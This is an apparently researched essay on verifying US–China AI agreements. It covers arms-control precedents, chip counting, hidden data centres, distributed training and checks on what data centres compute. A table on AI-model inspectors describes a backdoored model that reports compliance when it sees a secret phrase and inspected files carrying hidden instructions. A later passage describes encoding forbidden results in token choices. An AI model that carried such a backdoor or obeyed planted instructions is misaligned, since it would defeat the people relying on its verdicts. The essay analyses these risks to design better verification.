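Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The agency that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so answering questions about weapons could reveal how to reach him. The CIA did infiltrate inspection teams, and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without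 the conflict between inspection and secrecy. That is hard to establish, because the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam and might have doubted even a clean report.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. But they could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so only inspectors could have checked such limits. Britain refused to admit inspectors because they would have seen how far its military stocks had run down. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

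### Why AI is hard to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors would see.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
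|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Best prospects for agreement: long-range missiles since the 1970s | Agreements with limited inspections or none: warships |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Agreements with intrusive inspections: nuclear material | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements: cyberweapons, drones, spacecraft since 1970 |

Spacecraft show how a technology ends up in the dead zone. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle. The Americans said the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed for a ban could expose sensitive information about American space systems.

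Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Inspectors may have to examine a model's inner workings to tell whether it is meant for an army. Since similar models will run in offices, factories and military headquarters, what inspectors learn from one could expose many others. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that these problems will block limits on military AI even when governments understand the technology better, and suggest regulating how states use it instead.

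Coe and Vaynman's data cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not components such as microprocessors. AI is closer to a component, so their forecast goes beyond their evidence. A limit on all large training runs would spare inspectors from having to tell military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman note that in the interwar years, a ban on all motor vehicles would similarly have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but it would have harmed the civilian economy.

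Inspectors could still see secrets by accident, because one data centre may hold those of thousands of customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests keeping AI data centres away from military sites and other computing, which it considers highly feasible within one or two years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Both measures would reduce accidental exposure. But if armies insist on large AI data centres on their own bases, the parties must either admit inspectors there or leave an obvious place to cheat.

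Governments can also make a technology easier to inspect by changing how they use it. A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that missiles, which had once looked much like space rockets, had also become easier to identify because they had moved into silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. The AI equivalent might be to run finished models on chips that cannot efficiently train new ones. Scher and Thiergart want governments to start developing this option early.

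Inspections would probably threaten China and the United States in different ways. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that controls its press and keeps more of its affairs secret, which describes China better than the United States. American companies, however, have more advanced models and methods that inspections could expose.

### What three treaties let inspectors see

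The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Early in the talks, the United States had proposed inspections of any missile facility at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either.

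The treaty instead allowed short-notice visits to listed sites: 20 a year at first, then 15, and finally ten. Each side could also station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, and for 13 years the United States kept up to 30 at a time at Votkinsk in Russia. The banned SS-20 missile had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how inspectors told the two apart by the neutrons they gave off, without needing to see the design.

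This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, since the negotiators reached a deal after finding less revealing inspections. But Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in the meantime. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that political uncertainty, including a change of leader, can itself make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. The INF inspections ended in 2001, so when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of having tested a banned cruise missile, neither side had a right to inspections that might have settled the dispute. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

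New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their design. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, complaining that the West wanted to inspect bomber bases that it was helping Ukraine attack. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

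Putin may have been looking for an excuse, but his complaint was what Coe and Vaynman's model would predict. The war had made the information inspectors could gather more dangerous to Russia, even though the inspections were no more intrusive than before. Similarly, two governments that accept AI inspections when relations are calm could find them intolerable in a crisis over Taiwan.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. Vaynman and Volpe treat it as the only agreement in the dead zone, and a flawed one. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that passed as civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Governments later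 spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspectors might expose its biological defence work and companies' trade secrets.

A ban on certain kinds of AI research would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, since a small team can do forbidden work with ordinary equipment. A limit on large data centres would be more like the INF Treaty, since the sites are big and each side can list and visit them.

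### Hiding everything except the answer

Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that would report only whether a state was complying. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 99 checking arrangements. International bodies account for 21% of them, but for nine of the 13 that deal with challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects a violation. Both sides have to believe that the third party is impartial and that no spies have joined it. Spies did join the inspectors in Iraq.

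Another approach is to restrict what the instruments can record. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 tested ways of checking the limit on explosion size in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, with one explosion in Nevada that August and another in Kazakhstan in September. In the American method, scientists lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and measured the size of the explosion by how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The cable might also have picked up electrical signals that revealed the bomb's design, so a protocol signed in 1990 let the host country block those signals. The treaty took effect that December, 16 years after the United States and the Soviet Union signed it.

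An information barrier puts a computer between the instrument and the inspector. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work on one for plutonium from weapons. A detector measured the radiation from a closed container, the computer compared the result with an agreed threshold, and a light showed only pass or fail. Deciding who should build the computer was difficult, because the owner of the plutonium could make it always show a pass and the inspectors could make it store the measurements. The three parties ended the project in 2002 without putting the system into use.

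In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way for inspectors to check whether a warhead presented for dismantling matches a genuine one without ever recording the secret design. Suppose that 400 neutrons from a beam pass through the genuine warhead at a certain point. The host secretly sets the detector behind that point to start at 600, so that its total will be 1,000, and sets every other detector to reach the same total. If the second warhead is identical, every detector reads 1,000 and the inspectors learn nothing about the design. If it lets 450 neutrons through at the first point, that detector reads 1,050, which shows that the warheads differ. The inspectors decide at random which set of detectors to use with each warhead, so a host that prepared false settings for a fake would risk exposure when the genuine warhead was tested with them.

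Researchers have tried this kind of check on metal blocks, but no treaty has used it. The check shows only that two objects match, so the inspectors must first be sure that one is a real warhead. They might choose it at random from a deployed missile.

### An AI inspector that forgets what it reads

Many questions about AI cannot be answered with a physical measurement. To find out whether a team is doing forbidden research, someone has to read its notes and code, and a human inspector would remember what they read. Cryptographic proofs can protect secrets in precisely defined calculations, but they are impractical for judging whether research is forbidden.

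Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose having an AI model do the inspection. The two sides would agree in advance on the model, the exact question, the material it may read and the answers it may give. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and database, can answer only yes or no, and keeps nothing it has read. Two governments might use such a model to check whether a laboratory's records describe a training run above the agreed limit.

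Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that software has an advantage over human inspectors because both sides can examine every byte of it and design it to retain no information. He describes a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined showed how organisations can examine code together and then run it on data they keep private from one another.

That advantage is weaker when the software is itself an AI model. Two governments could confirm that they had identical copies of the model's weights, but could not reliably predict its behavior from them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that methods for interpreting models cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

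| What both sides would have to trust | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The model has no hidden bias | Its developer trained it to report compliance whenever it sees a secret phrase |
| The files cannot manipulate the model | The inspected side hides instructions in them |
| The answers reveal nothing else | Inspectors ask too many questions: 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility in a million |
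| Nothing leaks from the machine | Its memory survives, or its timing and power use give clues |
| The files are genuine and complete | The inspected side leaves out the forbidden work |

Some of these problems have practical remedies. Shumailov and colleagues imagine building the model into a chip that inspectors could X-ray and compare with its blueprints. The chip would sit in a cage that blocks radio signals, and cutting its power would erase its memory. Both sides could also approve each question and limit how many are asked. Inspectors would need other evidence that the files are genuine, such as the results of repeating part of the computation.

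Choosing the model is harder. If both sides have the weights, the inspected side can practise on its own copy until it finds wording that fools the model. If only one side has them, the other has to trust a model it can't check. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that AI inspectors of this kind were one to four years away, and said that the models would first have to become much harder to manipulate.

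Limited ability is less of an obstacle to using AI models as inspectors than it was. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, to check solutions to a simple colouring puzzle, it was right only 35% of the time. Current models are far more capable. But a more capable inspector is not necessarily more trustworthy, and if it did leak information, it could reveal more because it could infer more from what it had read.

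The hardware also has to keep the secrets safe. Harack thinks the protections in current AI chips are probably good enough for commercial models, but doubts they would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. AI could start with less sensitive work. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests using it to compare the reports that states submit about their biological activities, which arrive in different languages and formats, and to flag gaps.

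### Research that rivals could do together

If each side distrusts equipment the other has built, the two could design it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* examines whether such work would be safe. It considers four dangers: joint research could make AI more capable in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm. The table gives the main concern in each of the paper's four research areas.

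| Area | Example | Main concern | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Measuring the compute used in a training run | Revealing details of hardware; a partner plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Better |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country shapes the standard to suit itself | Better |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | The same tools help build more capable models, and a partner could tamper with them | Worse |
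| Evaluations | Joint tests of models | Revealing methods that bring out dangerous abilities | Worse |

Verification can protect secrets because a check can be limited to facts that both sides already know. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved cameras of a set resolution. Rivals have also shared safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

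The ranking is a judgment by 22 researchers, all at Western institutions, and covers risks but not benefits. Chinese officials might see more danger in joint work on hardware because they fear that the United States would tamper with exported chips. The paper suggests guarding against planted flaws by developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

Some testing has already begun without the two governments. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, describes a site where the start-up Lucid Computing tests such equipment on racks of Nvidia chips. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo cites the 1988 experiment as a model, but in that experiment both American and Soviet scientists took the measurements.

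## Counting chips and finding hidden data centres

Before inspectors can check what a country's chips are doing, they need to know how many chips it has and where they are. The fewer chips a forbidden training run needs, the more accurate the count has to be.

### How many chips a forbidden run would need

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, might manage 40% of that in training, or 4 × 10¹⁴. To finish in *t* seconds, a developer needs

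10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × *t*)

chips. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, so the run takes about 29,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, while Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the figure at 150. The run would therefore need roughly 40 megawatts.

The table repeats the calculation for two other chips and for a slower run. The chip speeds come from Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

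| Chip | Operations a second (16-bit) | Chips for a 100-day run | Chips for a two-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 29,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 12,900 | 1,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.6 × 10¹⁵ | 48,000 | 6,600 |

GB200s come in racks of 72 that draw about 120 kilowatts each, so the 100-day run would fill 179 racks and draw about 21 megawatts, plus cooling. Scher and Thiergart say that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. At that rate, a run that takes 40 megawatts today would take about 4 megawatts in five years.

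The two-year run on H100s would need only five or six megawatts. Developers do not normally train for that long, because a rival who starts later with better chips and software will finish first. Rahman calculates the longest worthwhile run as

*T* = 1 / (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃),

where the three terms are the annual growth rates, in natural logarithms, of chip performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates *T* is about four and a half months. Under a strict agreement that held growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, it would be 740 days. An agreement that slowed AI down would thus also give a cheater more time to finish.

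These numbers are small compared with the world's stock of chips. Analysts usually measure that stock in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by an H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that this ignores memory and software, which also affect a chip's usefulness. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 through 2025. A count that missed 1% of them would miss 200,000, enough for nearly seven of the 100-day runs at once.

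### Following chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to count because few factories make them. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could start with the lithography machines that print the circuits. If they know how many machines a factory has and how many silicon wafers it processes, they can work out the maximum number of chips it could have made.

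Later stages provide separate checks. Packaging plants join each processor to stacks of fast memory. An H100 uses five, so a plant that received 500,000 stacks can have made at most 100,000 H100s. Server makers then install the chips and record who bought them. At each stage, inspectors can compare what went in with what came out, much as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking the most advanced lithography machines could prevent secret chip production for years.

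Chinese production is the main gap in this method. Huawei's manufacturer uses an older type of lithography machine, so a register of the newest machines would miss the 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei may make this year. The United States would need inspectors inside Chinese factories, and China would presumably want the same access in Taiwan and Arizona. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which describes a proposal from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, calls control of new chips "easy" because all the factories are in the United States, China or countries that depend on them. Counting the chips may be easy, but it would be much harder to persuade China to open its chip factories while the United States is trying to hold those factories back.

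Older chips are already scattered. High-Flyer, the investment firm that founded DeepSeek, had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s by mid-2022, before the American controls began, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Sales records can show who first bought such chips but not always who has them now. Most of the world's stock is easier to trace because five American companies own about 71% of it, by Epoch AI's estimate.

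The AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips using sales records and the visibility of large sites. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, say about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Both figures come from one proposal, so the second does not confirm the first.

### Registries, serial numbers and location checks

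Once inspectors have found a chip, they need to keep track of it. In a chip registry, each owner reports its chips and their locations, and updates the entry when it sells or moves them. Inspectors then visit and check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With 1% missing, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of discovery, however big the data centre is.

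Counting chips works only if inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake. Scher and Thiergart call ordinary serial numbers "not adversarially robust", since anyone can copy a number onto another device. A better method is to store a secret cryptographic key inside each chip, which the chip uses to prove its identity. H100s already have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would stay secret if a major government had the chip and tried to extract it.

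The same key could help locate a chip from a distance. A server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within four milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A cheater can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. But a cheater who extracts the key can have a different machine answer from the declared location. The method also cannot locate chips that never connect to a network.

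Each government would also worry about what else a location feature could do. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely, according to a notice quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Gizmodo, citing Reuters, also reported that American authorities had hidden trackers in selected shipments of AI chips. After that, Beijing would probably accept location checks only on hardware that its own engineers had helped design.

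In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure new chips would take at least two years to develop and more than another year to replace most of the existing stock. A tamper-proof case fitted around existing chips might take two or three years in all, but someone would first have to find the chips.

They argue that physical access can substitute for technology that is not ready. Inspectors could count chips by hand, install cameras to watch them, and jointly monitor every gate through which equipment enters or leaves. They thought all of this was feasible within about a year or two if governments agreed to it. Inspectors could also compare a site's power use with what its listed chips should draw, although a mixture of old and new chips makes that difficult. Baker and colleagues would add a check used in nuclear inspections, which is to study a building's design for hidden rooms.

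Scher and Thiergart consider how to check a government that is willing to spend billions of dollars on AI, and possibly billions more on evading the checks. They warn against assuming that states will train models the way companies do now, since companies choose their methods to save money. They think a good system should make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long, or raise its cost on a similar scale. Giving inspectors access to declared sites could help a lot, because guards and cameras there can make up for weak security in the chips, but inspectors cannot visit sites they don't know about.

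### What smuggling reveals about the count

Enforcing export controls has already tested how well the US government can track chips that buyers want to hide. In a Florida case, prosecutors said two men had used a fake property company in Tampa to ship Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Fortune, 2026). About 400 A100s got through. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over a scheme worth $2.5 billion. The accused allegedly passed audits with false documents and dummy equipment, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Dummy equipment could also fool inspectors who only count boxes during a site visit.

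Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total amount smuggled in two ways. The first starts with public allegations, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI then assumes that investigators have noticed about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate it bases partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. After allowing for false or exaggerated allegations, it estimates a total of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

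The second method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each might sell, which gives 700,000. Epoch AI combines the two into its median of 660,000, but the result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, which nobody has measured.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, put smuggling in 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI compares its own total with ChinaTalk's 452,000. But ChinaTalk's figure builds on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

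Under an agreement, Beijing could order Chinese companies to declare their smuggled chips. But a government planning to cheat would especially want to leave these chips undeclared, because American sales records list them as being outside China. Licensed sales would add to China's compute, but they would be easier to track because both governments would start with a record of the chips. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the American rule of January 2026 could permit exports of up to a million chips to China.

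### Searching for undeclared sites

A state that does not declare some of its chips still has to house, power and cool them. Scher and Thiergart list several kinds of evidence that intelligence agencies could look for.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | How a state could avoid giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Construction, cooling equipment and power lines | Use an existing factory or data centre |
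| Infrared images | A building that stays at a steady temperature day and night | Build underground or beside other sources of heat |
| Power records | Demand that no known activity explains | Split the site up, or generate power off the grid |
| Purchases | Orders for chips, cooling and networking equipment | Buy through front companies or military budgets |
| People | Leaks, whistleblowers, or experts who stop publishing | Keep the staff small and isolated |

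Satellites are better at finding a large building than at showing what is in it. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data-centre power use, and about 500 data centres worldwide had more than ten megawatts of capacity. A state could hide chips in one of those. It could also generate its own power, since a naval reactor can supply tens of megawatts or more.

Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, which would draw about six megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think searching for data centres may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter. The 29,000 H100s used in the 100-day run would make a cluster between those two sizes, and the 4,000 used in the two-year run would make one smaller than both.

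Spending and staff might reveal a site that satellites miss. At the prices Rahman uses, 29,000 H100s with their servers and networking would cost about $1.5 billion. Large training runs also need frequent repairs, and any technician who makes them could become an informant. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults and other problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours.

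The need for repairs is also the main weakness of hiding a data centre on the sea floor. Teague and colleagues examine whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100s in sealed underwater capsules. Once running, such a site would be hard to detect. A current of just 0.17 metres a second would keep the warming of the water below 0.3°C, too little to distinguish from natural variation. Microphones would have to be within about five to 20 kilometres to pick up the site, probably inside the other country's territorial waters, and the hum of its transformers would resemble the noise of ships and wind farms.

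Building the site would be much harder to conceal. Only 20 or 30 ships in the world may be able to lay the power cables, and satellites can follow them. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would do better with a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract little attention. Such a site may be easier to detect once it is operating, but it is harder to spot while it is being prepared.

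How long a site has to stay secret matters as much as its size. Suppose spies have a 5% chance each month of discovering it. A 100-day training run has an 84% chance of finishing undetected, but a two-year run has only a 29% chance. A cheater can use fewer chips and risk discovery for longer, or use more chips and leave more traces at once.

### One run spread over thousands of sites

A state could also split a training run across many small clusters. In the method Rahman studies, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites average their changes over the internet. An ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second is enough. Bandwidth limits and traffic monitoring would do little to stop this, because each site can send less data than many households and disguise its traffic pattern.

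The cost rises steeply with the size of the run. Rahman assumes that each site has less computing power than 16 H100s, the threshold at which MIRI's draft agreement would require registration, and that the run can last up to two years.

| Size of run | Unregistered sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

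The largest run would use about 75,000 H100s, some 19 times as many as a single site would need to do the same training over two years. It would also produce a worse model, because the copies of the model diverge between updates and each site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a small one for too long. Rahman estimates that the model would be only as good as one from an efficient run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence, since the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 200 times less than this run would use.

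More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If each site had a 0.1% chance of being found in a year, 34 sites would have a 93% chance of all staying hidden for two years. For 4,706 sites, the chance would be less than one in 10,000. But finding one small cluster would not necessarily prove it was part of a bigger run.

Small sites are therefore a serious problem for an agreement with a limit as low as MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP, but a much less serious one at 10²⁶. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, suggests requiring registration for clusters with a lot of memory as well as fast ones. Fifty A100s, for example, are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have about three times the memory, which makes them better for a scattered run. Rahman also ranks chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites among the most effective countermeasures. Chip tracking is especially useful because a scattered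 run needs many more chips in total.

### How much a hidden stock could achieve

If governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, as the AI Futures Project estimates, they would miss 300,000 H100-equivalents out of 20 million. Gathered in one place, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group nevertheless calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The group's plan lets declared data centres keep training better models for years under a rising limit, so the secret project would have to overtake rivals with far more compute.

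Under MIRI's halt, the secret project would have no such competition. The same 300,000 chips could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in less than three hours, though they would need far longer to produce a model better than those already in use. An agreement to stop AI may therefore need a more accurate inventory than an agreement to slow it down.

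## Checking what a declared data centre computes

An inspector who has counted the chips in a declared data centre still does not know what they are computing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of claims a government might want to check: that certain chips only run inference, that the model they run has passed agreed tests, and that a training run uses agreed code and data. The operator will want to prove such a claim without handing over its weights, training data or customers' requests.

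Most proposals involve repeating a small part of the work. If the operator says that a tested model gave a certain answer, a second computer can run that model on the same request and compare the answers. To check a training run, the second computer can start from a saved copy of the weights, repeat some of the training and compare the result with the next saved copy. It is harder to prove that a data centre ran only inference, because the records have to account for everything the chips did. Baker and colleagues therefore treat confirming the declared work and ruling out undeclared work as separate tasks, and point out that a cheater will exploit whichever check is weaker.

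### Following one request

An operator can commit to its records without revealing them by using a hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work out the file from the hash. Once an inspector has the hash, the operator cannot later substitute a different file. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, builds a complete procedure on this:

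1. A customer's request enters the data centre through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The answer leaves through the same tap.
2. The tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends the inspector nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the traffic and lists which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, perhaps much later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The operator feeds the matching traffic, the model and a record of the settings into a few isolated computers inside its own data centre. They check that the traffic produces the same hashes.
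6. The computers run the model on the request again and compare the new answer with the recorded one.
7. They release only a verdict, or the hashes of any suspect records.

An operator that cannot produce traffic matching a hash fails the check. If the answers differ, the operator may have lied about the model or the settings, or there may have been a technical fault.

Both sides have to trust the machine that repeats the work, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". Cankaya proposes using at least three computers with different hardware and software, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All would receive the same inputs, and no result would leave the room unless their results matched. Large models also need fast AI chips, which both sides might not fully trust. A small, simple computer would send these chips the request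 but not the answer the operator had declared, so a compromised chip could not simply send that answer back.

The procedure suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, so a tap around them mostly intercepts requests and answers. A training run may use a whole cluster, in which case the taps must either surround all of it or intercept the much heavier traffic between its parts.

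### How many records to check

The formula for finding missing chips also works for false records. If a fraction *f* of the recorded segments is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

With *f* = 1% and *k* = 300, this is again about 95%. With *f* = 0.1%, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of success, and the inspector needs about 3,000 to reach 95%.

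The number of checks needed depends on the limit in the agreement. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. If every segment represents the same amount of computation, an operator hiding a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year's records must falsify about 8% of the segments, and 37 checks give a 95% chance of catching it. To hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, the operator would have to falsify only 0.08%, and the inspector would need about 3,800 checks for the same chance.

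Sampling cannot find work that left no record, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator also account for its chips' time and show that the unexplained hours are too few to carry out a violation.

### Why an honest answer can fail to match

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chips are handling at once.

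These tiny differences sometimes change which token (a word or part of a word) the model produces next, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same question 1,000 times, always choosing the token it rated most likely, and gave 80 different answers. Models also normally choose tokens partly at random. *DiFR* removes this randomness as a source of variation by giving both computers the same starting number for their random choices. More than 98% of tokens then match.

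The inspector scores the remaining mismatches by how much higher the inspector's computer rated its own token than the declared one. Rounding usually changes the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, so the mismatches it causes have low scores. To set the tolerance, the inspector runs the agreed model on every permitted type of machine and measures how much the scores vary. The check fails if the average score over many tokens falls outside that range. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a cheaper version that stored its weights less precisely.

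Permitting more types of machine widens the tolerance. When the honest results for one model came from both A100 and H200 chips, a small change in how randomly the model chose its words became harder to detect. But a tight tolerance causes false alarms. By the same sampling formula, if 1% of honest segments fail the test, 300 checks have a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm. To keep that chance below 5%, no more than about one honest segment in 5,800 can fail.

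An operator could also use the tolerance to smuggle out the results of forbidden work by encoding them in its choice of acceptable tokens. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the total would be 40 million bits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is a worst case, because it assumes that the chips are fully busy and the operator can manipulate every answer.

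The tolerance may be unnecessary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran widely used, unmodified software and got identical results whenever the type of chip, the software, the number format, the division of work between chips and the number of simultaneous requests were the same. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step. Results did vary with some software for compressed models, because the chip adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, but operators can avoid that software.

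Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the exact rounding of four types of Nvidia chip, and tested it on a full pass through a model with four billion weights. The program would make the comparison a pass-or-fail test, but it is not yet built for speed, and an agreement with China would need an equivalent for Huawei's chips. Chinese developers may not find it onerous to make their results reproducible. DeepSeek has published software that gives the same result however many requests the chips are handling, and says that it slows them only a little.

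### Checks that do not repeat the work

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing anything about the private data involved. Such proofs would remove the need for a shared room of computers, but they are slow to produce. According to Cankaya's working paper, one A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Three hundred such proofs would take the same chip 2.8 days, which is manageable for an audit, but Kimi K3 is more than 200 times as large as that model. The proofs also use whole numbers, and nobody has yet combined them with an exact copy of the chips' rounding.

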